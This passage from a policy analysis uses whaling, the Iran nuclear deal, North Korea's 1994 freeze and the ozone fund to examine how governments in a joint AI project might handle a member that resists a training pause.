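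By this measure, Japan's exit reduced the harm. Japan's catch fell by more than half in four years, and its Antarctic hunt ended. The catch had been rising before the exit, from 488 in 2016 to 640 in 2018, so the fall did not continue an earlier trend. But Japan took more Bryde's whales, going from none in 2018 to 187 in each year from 2019 to 2022.

The catch fell partly because Japan, by leaving, gave up its right under the treaty to kill whales for science in international waters. The Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, explains that the government kept its whalers within 200 nautical miles of the coast because it feared lawsuits under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Japan had promised to stop Antarctic whaling when it announced its departure, and Nelson (2019), in *Japan's Whaling Plans Risk Int'l Trade Pushback*, calls this an important caveat. The Commission lost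 little control, because it had never been able to limit the research hunts, and Japan offered to keep sending it catch figures.

So a majority should compare what a member would do after leaving with what it already does. If the tenth government were exploiting a research exemption to train large models, its departure might add less danger than the other nine feared. But Japan also had to obey a law that applied outside the Commission, and no comparable treaty limits the size of the models a government may train at home. A joint AI project therefore could not count on a departing member to restrain itself.

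### Whether the threat of exit softened the majority

The majority made most of its concessions before the moratorium took effect. It gave the industry more than three years to wind down. In the closing hours of the 1982 meeting, members repeatedly voted for higher short-term quotas than a committee had recommended, and the official who described this to Congress admitted that the victory "was not cost-free." Peru and Japan then got extra catches in return for dropping their objections. These concessions won the cooperation of governments that could lawfully have kept whaling without leaving, so they are better evidence of the power of an opt-out than of an exit threat.

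After the ban began, the majority refused even small requests. Papers Past's *Whaling loopholes tightened on killing* reports that in 1988 Japan asked for 210 minke whales for its coastal communities, met resistance and did not push for a vote. Japan later reduced the request to 50, which the members refused at the International Whaling Commission's *2000 Annual Meeting* (2000), as they had in previous years, although Japan had just taken 439 whales in the Antarctic under research permits. In 2002 Japan issued research permits for its coast and took 50 minke whales there, the same number it had requested.

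The members came closest to a compromise in 2010, when they considered a draft that would have allowed limited commercial hunting for ten years, with lower catches and international supervision. They failed to agree on it at their meeting in Morocco. Some members were evidently willing to make concessions to keep the whaling countries under common rules, but there were not enough of them. Japan stayed for another eight years, which must have made its later threats less convincing. Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018) says that Japan's retreat to its own waters resembles a compromise some members had proposed years earlier, but that the Commission would probably not have adopted it because many members wanted whaling to end completely.

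Fear of a split affected some votes. In 2018 Russia abstained on Japan's proposal, explaining that it did not want to divide the Commission further. The abstention barely helped Japan, because it needed three times as many supporters as opponents.

The American threat to leave the Universal Postal Union worked partly because a simple majority could change the rates and the other members needed access to the American market. The whaling majority could lift its ban only with three quarters of the votes, and it would lose little if Japan left. In the break-even calculation, the added danger *d* was close to zero, so the majority could accept any probability of exit. The majority in a joint AI project might also need three quarters of the votes to end a pause, but it would have much more to fear from a member leaving.

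### How a temporary halt became permanent

When the moratorium began, people on both sides expected it to be short. *1985 whale quota to be hammered out* (Papers Past, 1984) calls it a five-year ban, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court described it as a five-year moratorium lasting until 1990. NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission* still calls it "a temporary ban". At the Commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a path back to commercial whaling, with support from St. Lucia and three other countries. Antigua and St. Lucia had both voted for the moratorium in 1982. Grenada, which had not sponsored the proposal, withdrew it on the last day of the meeting (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026).

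The voting rule explains much of why the moratorium has lasted. Passing it in 1982 took a three-quarters majority, which its 25 supporters barely reached, and lifting it takes the same majority. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution declaring the moratorium no longer necessary, but the ban stayed in force. If a ten-member AI project used the same rule, starting or ending a pause would take eight votes, so three governments could keep a pause in force against the wishes of the other seven.

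The objectors argue that the majority ignored its own scientists. In 1972 the Scientific Committee found that a blanket moratorium could not be justified scientifically, because each stock needed separate management. It also warned that a ban would probably reduce research when the Commission needed more of it, since whaling ships supplied much of the data. Sumi adds that the ban covered the minke whale, which was in no danger of extinction, but let Alaskan natives hunt the much rarer bowhead. In his view, opponents of whaling had little interest in gathering the data that the 1990 review required, because uncertainty kept the ban in place.

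This argument is strong for the 1990s but weaker for 1982. The Committee's advice was ten years old by the time of the vote, and the whaling countries had given others good reason to distrust them. The Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports on a huge scale. An observer from the UN's food agency told the 1982 meeting that current catches were mostly sustainable, but that some governments were withholding data the scientists needed. The text also committed the Commission only to "consider" new limits. Once the scientists had produced a safe procedure, though, the Commission could no longer justify a total ban by uncertainty alone. Many members had come to oppose whaling itself, so no evidence about stocks would have changed their votes.

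Defenders of the moratorium point to its results. In Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026), Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said the ban had literally saved the great whales from extinction. That probably gives it too much credit, since the Commission had already stopped factory fleets from hunting blue, fin, humpback, right and gray whales. But the total catch did fall under the ban, and if the ban had expired in 1990, its supporters would have needed three quarters of the votes to renew it.

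A dissenting member of an AI project could fear the same drift. Take the earlier example of a government that loses 1 for each month of pause and will accept up to nine months. If it thinks a six-month pause has a one-in-ten chance of lasting five years, it expects an average of 11.4 months, which is too long. But it can wait and leave only if the others vote for an extension. Fear of a permanent pause should make it leave early only if waiting would weaken its outside option, perhaps because its engineers would take other jobs. Japan could wait for three decades partly because the research hunts kept its whaling fleet in use.

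The majority could give governments that oppose a pause more reason to wait by stating in writing what would end it, such as an explanation of the models' attacks and a successful test of the remedy. The whaling countries had a date for a review, but no agreed result that would oblige anyone to lift the ban.

### Where whaling is a poor guide

Whaling damages whale stocks slowly. One British scientist whom Sumi quotes estimated that there were at least half a million Antarctic minke whales, and that Japan's planned research catch would take about 0.1 percent of them a year. The Commission could spend years passing resolutions against Norway without risking the stock, while nine governments watching a former partner train a dangerous model might have only months to act.

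Other countries can also count whaling ships and inspect the meat in markets, though the Soviet falsifications went undetected for a long time. A government that resumed AI training in a guarded data center could hide more of its activity. It would also gain more from its partners' restraint, because training alone might give it a lasting lead, while a whaler whose rivals stop may get better prices.

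The biggest difference is how much harm a single defector can do. Even at its peak in 2014, Norway's hunt took 736 whales and did not weaken the protection of whales elsewhere. If one government lost control of a sufficiently capable AI system, the restraint of the other nine would not protect them.

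## Iran's step-by-step breaches of the nuclear deal, 2019–2020

Unlike Norway, which could lawfully ignore the whaling moratorium because it had objected in time, Iran had no opt-out from the nuclear deal it accepted in 2015. From 2019 it broke the deal's limits one after another, announcing what it was doing and insisting that it was not leaving. This is probably the best-documented case of graduated noncompliance. The deal resembled a partial pause, because Iran had to keep a dangerous technology below agreed levels for a fixed number of years, under inspection.

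### What the deal limited and what Iran lost

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power stations need uranium enriched to a few percent, while bombs need about 90 percent.

Iran negotiated the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015) reproduces the text. For ten years Iran could run no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its Natanz plant. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, and enrich nothing at its second plant, Fordow. It could test a few advanced centrifuges but not collect the uranium they enriched. In return, the other parties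 lifted sanctions, including those on Iran's banks, oil sales and shipping. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. Sixteen days later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran was keeping all its commitments, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran and the NPT*. By November Trump had restored the American sanctions, so Iran remained under every limit but had lost much of the relief it had received in return.

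### Five steps in eight months

After waiting a year, Iran announced on May 8, 2019, that it would stop observing the deal's limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and of heavy water, which some reactors use. The Supreme National Security Council's *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019) gave the remaining parties sixty days to restore Iran's oil and banking business, or Iran would take further steps. Iran exceeded the uranium limit on July 1. The limit was 300 kilograms of a uranium gas, which cont
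ains 202.8 kilograms of uranium, and the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) records that inspectors measured 205.0 kilograms.

When the sixty days ran out, Iran began enriching uranium above 3.67 percent. On July 8 it told the IAEA that it had reached about 4.5 percent, and the agency used its instruments at Natanz to confirm that enrichment was over the limit.

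In early September 2019, Iran stopped observing the deal's limits on centrifuge research. At a pilot plant in Natanz, the IAEA (2019) found 56 advanced centrifuges installed or being installed, though none was yet running on uranium. Iran also began collecting enriched uranium from its research centrifuges, which the deal forbade.

Iran's next breach was at the Fordow plant. On November 5 it asked inspectors to be there the following day, and the IAEA reported that they verified workers had connected a cylinder of uranium gas to the centrifuges. Enrichment started on November 9 in two of the plant's six cascades, which are chains of linked centrifuges. By January 22 all six were running, with 1,044 centrifuges in total.

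On January 5, 2020, two days after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran abandoned the last major limit on its program, which capped the number of centrifuges. The Iranian government's *I.R. of Iran's Fifth Step Statement on JCPOA Commitments Reduction* (2020) declared that the program no longer faced any operational restriction. This was the most sweeping of the five announcements, but it had the least immediate effect. Two months later, the IAEA had seen no resulting change, and the main plant at Natanz still used no more than 5,060 of the old centrifuges. Iran did not start enriching there with advanced centrifuges until November 2020, when it added 174 of them, according to the IAEA (2020).

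### How Iran made each breach hard to punish

Iran took its steps about sixty days apart. The deadlines gave the remaining parties repeated reasons to make an offer, and during this period France tried to bring Iran and the United States into negotiations. Davenport and Masterson (2020), of the Arms Control Association, which supports arms agreements, noted that Iran called its fifth announcement final and set no new deadline.

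Iran chose its first breach shrewdly, because it could blame Washington for pushing it over the limits on its stockpiles of enriched uranium and heavy water. A few days earlier, the United States had revoked the waivers that let foreign buyers take Iran's surplus of both, as NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, pointed out. However, Iran could also have produced less, or diluted the surplus uranium as the deal allowed.

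Iran also claimed that paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal gave it a legal right to act. Under paragraph 36, a party with a complaint takes it to a joint commission and then to ministers or an advisory board. If the problem remains and the party considers it serious, the party may stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part." The European governments replied that Iran had never started this procedure. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif said Iran had started and finished it in 2018, through three letters to the EU's foreign policy chief.

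Iran had a better argument under paragraph 26, which records its statement that it would treat restored American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments in whole or in part. The paragraph does not require using the dispute procedure first. But like the French paragraph in the Luxembourg compromise, it records one side's view without saying that the others agree. The Europeans had grounds to reject Iran's legal case, though it was strong enough to make a harsh punishment look unfair.

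Iran promised to reverse each step. In its May 2019 statement, it said it would resume its commitments whenever the other parties met its demands. In January 2020, Zarif wrote that all five steps were reversible, according to the state news agency IRNA. President Hassan Rouhani compared the first step to surgery meant "to save the JCPOA, not to end it," in a speech quoted by The Iran Primer.

Inspections continued throughout, and in March 2020 the IAEA still had daily access to Natanz and Fordow on request. Iran was also still issuing long-term visas to its inspectors. The Arms Control Association, in *The IAEA's March Reports on Iran's Nuclear Activities Raise Questions*, took this as a sign that Iran meant its breaches as pressure on the other parties. That reading is convincing, because the breaches could put pressure on Europe only if they were visible, and they might have looked like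 a dash for a bomb if nobody could measure them. But Iran was not fully open. It was making centrifuge parts from carbon fiber that the agency had not kept under surveillance, and inspectors had found uranium particles at a site Iran had not declared.

Sanctions, let alone an attack, would have been hard to justify over 2.2 kilograms of uranium. According to The Iran Primer, the breaches up to the end of August 2019 were reversible and made no significant difference to breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, which had been twelve months under the deal. By November the stockpile had grown to 372 kilograms, far below the 1,050 or so that Iran would have to enrich further for a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves*. By February 19, 2020 it was 1,020.9 kilograms, five times the limit, although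 Iran had enriched about a quarter of it to no more than 2 percent. The total had become serious, but there was no single day when the other parties plainly had to act.

### What the Europeans did

When Iran set its first deadline, Britain, France, Germany and the EU rejected "any ultimatums" but did not say what they would do if Iran carried out its threat, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Breach Nuclear Deal*. Their main offer was INSTEX, a trading company the three countries had founded in January 2019.

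INSTEX was supposed to let companies trade with Iran without sending money across the border. Suppose a German firm sells medicine to an Iranian hospital, while a French firm buys pistachios from an Iranian grower. The French firm pays the German one through INSTEX, and the hospital pays the grower through a matching company in Iran. This works only if imports and exports roughly balance. Once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, Iran had little left to sell there, and European governments never supplied the euros needed to cover the gap, as Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* explains.

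INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of blood treatment medicine worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten governments, voted to dissolve it three years later. *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), a statement by Britain, France and Germany, says that Iran blocked every later proposal for political reasons. A Bourse & Bazaar article, whose author had helped propose such a company in 2018, mostly blames Europe for investing so little. Iran did obstruct INSTEX, but even with Iran's full cooperation the company would have handled mostly trade in humanitarian goods, and Iran had asked for its oil and banking business back.

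On January 14, 2020, eight months after Iran's first announcement, the three governments started the dispute procedure themselves. In the E3's *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020), they said that the breaches had "increasingly severe and non-reversible" implications for the spread of nuclear weapons, and that they were not joining the American campaign of maximum pressure.

The procedure gave the parties about 35 days to settle the complaint, unless they agreed to extend it. Any of the three European governments could then notify the UN Security Council, which would vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If the Council did not pass a resolution within 30 days, the old UN sanctions would return. A single permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing the resolution, and neither Russia nor China could use a veto to protect Iran. But this would restore all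 the old UN sanctions at once, a drastic response to a series of small breaches. The Europeans could also have withdrawn some of their own concessions, since paragraph 36 allows a partial response, but American sanctions had already ended most of the trade they could threaten to cut.

On January 20 Zarif responded that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if the Europeans took the case to the Security Council, IRNA's *Zarif* (2020) reported. The treaty requires all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Members can withdraw on three months' notice, which North Korea had given. In April 2019 Zarif had already mentioned leaving, and that June the head of the Iranian parliament's nuclear committee had threatened it. But Iran's supreme leader has the final say on nuclear matters, and Iran never gave formal notice. On January 24 the EU's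 foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, extended the timetable, citing the complexity of the issues, in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* (2020).

### What Iran's leverage won

Iran did not get what it asked for. European oil purchases did not resume, Iranian banks remained under American sanctions, and INSTEX, the European trade channel, carried one small shipment. More European governments invested in INSTEX after the breaches began, but it already existed by then, and the pandemic helped bring about its only sale.

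The Europeans did tolerate Iran's breaches. They took eight months to start the dispute procedure and then let it continue without a resolution. When the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions in 2020, the E3 (2020) answered that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal, and the sanctions stayed off for another five years. Iran's threats probably explain only part of this restraint. The three governments had opposed the American exit from the start and wanted to preserve the deal for their own reasons. Borrell's extension came four days after Zarif's threat, so the threat may have influenced it, but the Europeans had already said on January 14 that they aimed to preserve the deal.

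Iran was also pressing Britain, France and Germany for something they could not provide. They could form a company and make statements, but they could not order private banks and oil firms to risk American penalties. In the postal dispute, by contrast, the other members could change the rates themselves. A majority that has paused an AI project can likewise end the pause by voting, so a dissenting member would be pressing governments able to give it what it wanted. Iran's failure to win back its oil trade is therefore weak evidence that a threat to leave an AI project would fail.

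A member that dissented from a pause would have a weaker excuse for breaching its commitments than Iran had. The United States broke the nuclear deal first, which made many governments reluctant to punish Iran for responding. If nine governments paused a project by a lawful vote, they would not have broken the agreement, and the tenth would have to argue that the charter was never meant to allow such a pause.

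### From small steps to bombed plants

Iran's later breaches were much larger. It began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, cut back inspections in February and began enriching to 60 percent in April. Talks on reviving the deal failed. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by June 13, 2025. On that day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working.

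Two months later the three European governments began the process of restoring UN sanctions, which the German Federal Foreign Office said would take 30 days. The sanctions returned in September. Iran did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in response, although Zarif had threatened in 2020 that it would leave over a referral to the Security Council alone. Iran's nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

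In November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, and that nobody outside Iran could account for the highly enriched uranium. The IAEA did not know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan was. Iran had declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

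The breaches of 2019 contributed to this outcome but did not make it inevitable. The American exit, sabotage of Iran's plants, the killing of one of its leading nuclear scientists and the failed talks also contributed. The early breaches removed limits that a later, larger breach would otherwise have had to cross. By the time Iran reached 60 percent, it had been above 3.67 percent for 21 months, and its engineers had gained experience with advanced centrifuges that they could not have gained under the deal.

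### The same method against an AI pause

The tenth government in the scenario could resist a six-month pause in the same way, starting with steps that do the others little harm and ending with training.

| Step | What the other nine could observe | Whether the government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding funds | The missed payment, on the day it falls due | Yes, by paying what it owes, though research may have lost time |
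| Recalling scientists | Who has left, but not what they do at home | Partly: they can return, but their colleagues at home keep what they taught them |
| Refusing inspections | The refusal, and afterwards only outside signs such as power use | Partly: inspectors can return, but may never learn what happened while they were away |
| Small training runs | The size of each run if inspectors are present, and little if they are not | No: it can delete the models but not what its engineers learned |

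Withholding money is the safest first step, because it can initially look like a budget delay. But it could backfire, because the other governments would have a reason to pause for longer if the missing money slowed safety research.

Recalling a few scientists looks just as mild, but recalling many would weaken the project and staff a restarted national program. The other nine governments could see how many scientists had left, but not whether they were on leave or working in a national laboratory.

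A government that copied Iran closely would keep inspectors in its data center after it resumed training, so that they could confirm how small the runs were. If it shuts them out first, as in the table, its partners have to consider that a supposedly small run might be large. Refusing inspections also leaves a gap in the inspectors' records that lasts after they return. In Iran, the IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record it needs to account for all the nuclear material. A gap in a data center's record would be harder to repair, because inspectors who return to Iran can at least look for the uranium and weigh it, whereas copies of a model could be anywhere.

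Iran's timetable would be too slow for a short pause. With sixty days between steps, the tenth government would reach its fourth step on the day the six-month pause ended. It would have to act every few weeks, which would give the others less time to make an offer and make its steps look more like preparation for leaving. In a two-year pause, it could move at Iran's pace.

The nine could rationally let several breaches pass. Suppose that the only available penalty is a severe one, such as cutting the government off from the project's chips, and that this makes it leave with probability *e* and otherwise brings it back into line. Let *b* be the danger its breaches have added so far, and *d* the danger it would add by leaving. Punishing it reduces the danger only if

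*e* × *d* < *b*.

In an invented example, *d* is 20 percentage points and *e* is one half, so the others should act once the breaches have added more than 10 points. If each step adds 3 points, they should tolerate three steps and respond to the fourth. If the government persuades them that a penalty has an 80 percent chance of driving it out, the limit rises to 16 points and they should tolerate five steps. An exit threat can therefore make room for further breaches even if the government never carries it out, and Zarif's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have served this purpose.

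If the other members could instead impose a milder penalty, such as suspending the government's vote or its access to new models, with only a 10 percent chance of driving it out, the limit would fall to 2 points and they should respond to the first step. This assumes the milder penalty works, which it may not. But a charter that sets a modest penalty for each kind of breach would at least give members something between the Europeans' two options, which were statements of concern and the return of all the old UN sanctions.

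The small training runs would probably be the most valuable breach to the tenth government and the hardest to reverse. The 2015 deal specified how Iran should get rid of surplus enriched uranium, by selling it abroad in exchange for natural uranium or by diluting it. A government could not get rid of knowledge in the same way. Developers use small runs to decide which data and methods to use in large ones, so a government that spent four months on them would return with much of what it needed for a frontier model, even if it deleted every file. The others could require it to share the results before readmitting it to the project's work. That would remove its advantage over them, but it would also give all ten governments knowledge that the pause was meant to delay until the research was done.

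## Payments that held a freeze together in North Korea and under the ozone treaty

Britain, France and Germany could offer Iran little besides the trading company INSTEX, but other governments have offered reluctant states far more to accept limits. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea oil and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium program, and the freeze lasted eight years. In 1990 the richer members of the ozone treaty created a fund that helped persuade India and China to give up chemicals that both wanted to produce. A majority that wants to pause a joint AI project could try to buy a dissenting member's consent in the same way.

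### North Korea's notice and the 1994 deal

On March 12, 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had asked to visit two sites that could have revealed how much plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, it had already made. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it. On June 11, one day before the notice period ended, North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States.

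In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 used fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, and American officials considered bombing the site. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes an 18-month crisis that ended on October 21, 1994, when the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

Under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994), North Korea would freeze its graphite reactors and related plants, and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would organize a consortium to build light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Until the first one was ready, North Korea would get heavy oil to replace the energy it was giving up. Deliveries were to reach 150,000 tons by October 1995 and then 500,000 tons a year, according to the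 Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group.

| Stage | North Korea's part | The other side's part |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month | Freeze the reactors and let the IAEA monitor them | None |
| Within three months | Reduce barriers to trade | Start the oil deliveries and reduce barriers to trade |
| When the parties sign the reactor contract | Accept routine inspections of plants outside the freeze | Build the reactors, with 2003 as the target date |
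| When much of the project is complete | Satisfy the IAEA that it has declared all its nuclear material | Deliver the key nuclear components, but only after this |
| When the project is complete | Finish dismantling the old reactors | Finish the new ones |

Under this schedule, neither side had to trust the other with much. The consortium could withhold the nuclear components until North Korea had accounted for its plutonium, and North Korea could keep its old reactors until it had new ones. But the schedule also let North Korea undo the freeze quickly if the deal failed.

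### What each side delivered

The freeze held from 1994 to 2002, with inspectors at Yongbyon throughout. It kept the small reactor idle, stopped work on two much larger ones and left the 8,000 fuel rods in storage. The rods contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. The CIA later estimated that the two larger reactors would have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least 30 bombs. North Korea was poor and might never have completed them, so that figure is an upper limit on what the freeze prevented. The freeze seems to have had a lasting benefit even though the deal collapsed. North Korea did not complete the two reactors afterwards, probably because they had deteriorated during eight years of neglect.

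North Korea received most of the promised oil, though often late. The reactors fell much further behind. The United States had promised its best efforts to conclude a supply contract within six months, but the contract took almost fourteen. The consortium poured the first concrete in August 2002, less than five months before the project's target year for completion, and gave up in 2006 with neither reactor built.

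Republicans won control of the U.S. Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them regarded the oil as a reward for blackmail. The administration had promised the oil but had to ask a hostile Congress for the money every year. Payments that last several years depend on legislators who may not yet be in office when ministers promise them.

### The collapse and the dispute over who broke the deal

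In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. American officials said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea denied. In November the consortium suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had only one day of notice left to give because it had used up the rest in 1993. It then separated the plutonium from the stored rods, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

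Each side could cite the text against the other. The freeze covered only graphite reactors and related plants, so an enrichment plant did not violate it directly. But North Korea had also promised to remain in the treaty and to take steps to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. North Korea complained that the reactors were years late and that Washington had not given its promised formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

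The American complaint was more serious. Construction delays are common, and the reactor promise had only a target date, whereas a secret enrichment program would have been a deliberate breach. North Korea's denials also look weak because it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010. Still, the consortium probably made a mistake by stopping the oil. North Korea was receiving it in return for the plutonium freeze, which was still working, and plutonium was its quickest route to a bomb.

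A joint AI project could face the same choice. Suppose the tenth government accepts payment for a pause, shuts down its large data center, and then secretly trains small models elsewhere. If the other nine stop all payments, it may restart the large data center too. They could instead divide the payment in advance, so that training small models forfeits only part of it and the government still has a reason to keep the large data center idle.

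North Korea's argument about the one remaining day also exposes a loophole. If a member of an AI project can suspend its withdrawal notice and later resume the countdown, it can keep the threat of an almost immediate exit for years. A charter could prevent this by stating that a suspended notice lapses, so the member has to start the notice period again.

### How the ozone fund brought in India and China

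In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known were CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries that used less than 300 grams of these chemicals per person a year got ten more years to comply.

Pfluger (2010) recounts in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that India and China refused to join the Protocol unless the industrialized countries paid all their extra costs. The two countries still used a small fraction of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, but they had 35 percent of the world's people, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Expected growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil threatened to double CFC production from its 1986 level, even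 if all four had followed the Protocol's schedule.

China did not dispute the danger. A spokesman for its environmental agency said that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals. India objected that rich countries had caused the problem. It wanted the technology as well as the money, because it feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes it could not make itself.

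The members met both demands in London in June 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that they created a three-year fund of $160 million, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers became members, so India and China could see that joining would bring in more money. The members also agreed to take every practicable step to transfer the best available substitutes on fair terms.

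The Indian and Chinese delegates told the London meeting that they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seventeen countries joined in the first year after the meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. By December 1992 a British minister was referring to a $240 million fund (Hansard, 1992).

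Trade was also a reason they joined. The Protocol restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, and Pfluger concludes that India ratified both to get the payments and to avoid sanctions. The two motives are somewhat easier to tell apart in the Chinese evidence. Chinese companies that exported refrigerators had to switch to substitutes to keep their foreign customers. Small foam makers that sold only within China didn't face that pressure, and the fund gave them their reason to switch.

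India and China were outsiders deciding whether to join, whereas the tenth government in the AI scenario is a member deciding whether to leave. The bargaining is similar because each government compares what it gets inside with what it gets outside. But unlike an outsider, a member that leaves could take home what it has learned from its partners.

### Which costs the fund paid and what it achieved

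The fund covers what the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* calls "all agreed incremental costs," meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. For example, if a refrigerator factory has to spend $3 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs, but the equipment saves $1 million in energy, the incremental cost is $2 million. The fund does not pay for a larger factory that the owner wanted anyway.

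The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* sets out the principles for payments from the treaty's fund. The fund should pay for the most cost-effective option, count no item twice and take savings into account. It pays higher running costs only for a transition period. The list includes patents, retraining and the cost of "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of factories, subject to cut-off dates. These dates stop companies from building factories just to be paid for closing them.

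Members also had to agree on who would control the money. If they cannot reach consensus, neither group can outvote the other, because a decision about the fund needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for payments and a majority of the other members.

Developing countries have some protection if the promised money does not arrive. Under the amended ozone treaty, their ability to comply depends on the promised finance and technology. If either falls short, a government can notify the other members that it cannot meet its obligations, and nobody can start noncompliance proceedings against it until the members have met and decided what to do. North Korea had no comparable procedure when the reactors fell behind schedule. A dissenting member of an AI project could benefit from one, but its partners would not want late payment to entitle it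 to resume training, so they could let it claim compensation instead.

By 2011, developing countries had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by more than 87 percent and had virtually phased out CFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). Most members met their targets early. Hansard (1997) records that the fund approved $62 million in 1997 to end 99 percent of China's production and use of halons, chemicals found in fire extinguishers, by 2006. By November 2026, the world had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

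The cost was modest. The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 add up to $6.2 billion, which counts some money twice because unspent funds carry over. The fund helped get poorer countries to give up chemicals that their governments had considered essential to growth, though the availability of substitutes and the trade restrictions also contributed. No other part of the treaty paid these countries to give up the chemicals.

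### When payments can hold a coalition together

Economists who study environmental treaties call a coalition internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this research. In the standard models, only two or three countries form a stable agreement without extra incentives, because each country prefers to let others pay to cut pollution.

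Their own example has four countries. Each earns more by polluting more, up to a point, and total pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. A coalition chooses the pollution levels that maximize its members' combined payoff, while each country outside it maximizes its own. The table shows each country's payoff if all four cooperate, and its payoff if it leaves while the other three continue cooperating.

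| Country | Payoff inside the full coalition | Payoff after leaving alone | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.412 | 13.333 | −0.079 |
| 2 | 7.912 | 7.833 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 3.412 | 3.333 | −0.079 |
| 4 | 3.076 | 4.500 | 1.424 |
| Total | 27.812 | 28.999 | |

Country 4 leaves because it has to cut its pollution by more than half and gets no benefit from cleaner air. Once it has left, one of the other three also gains by leaving, which leaves a coalition of two. But if a country that leaves loses at least 1.424, in money or reputation, country 4 stays and the full coalition is stable.

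The other three countries could together afford to pay country 4 to stay. They get 24.736 in total when all four cooperate but only 21.742 without country 4, so they could pay it 1.424 and still be much better off. But each of them would then prefer to leave. If country 1 paid a third of that amount, its payoff would fall to 12.937, less than the 13.333 it could get by leaving and letting the other two pay.

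Payments can hold a coalition together only if the members' total payoff is at least the sum of what each could get by leaving alone. In the example, the members have 27.812 to share but would need 28.999, so no division works. Payments and a leaving cost can succeed together where neither is enough alone. The paper's figures imply that a leaving cost of 0.3 for every country would reduce the sum they need to 27.799, slightly less than they have. Country 4 would then accept a payment of 1.124 to stay, which the others could make without wanting to leave themselves. The ozone treaty similarly combined money for members with restrictions on trade with outsiders.

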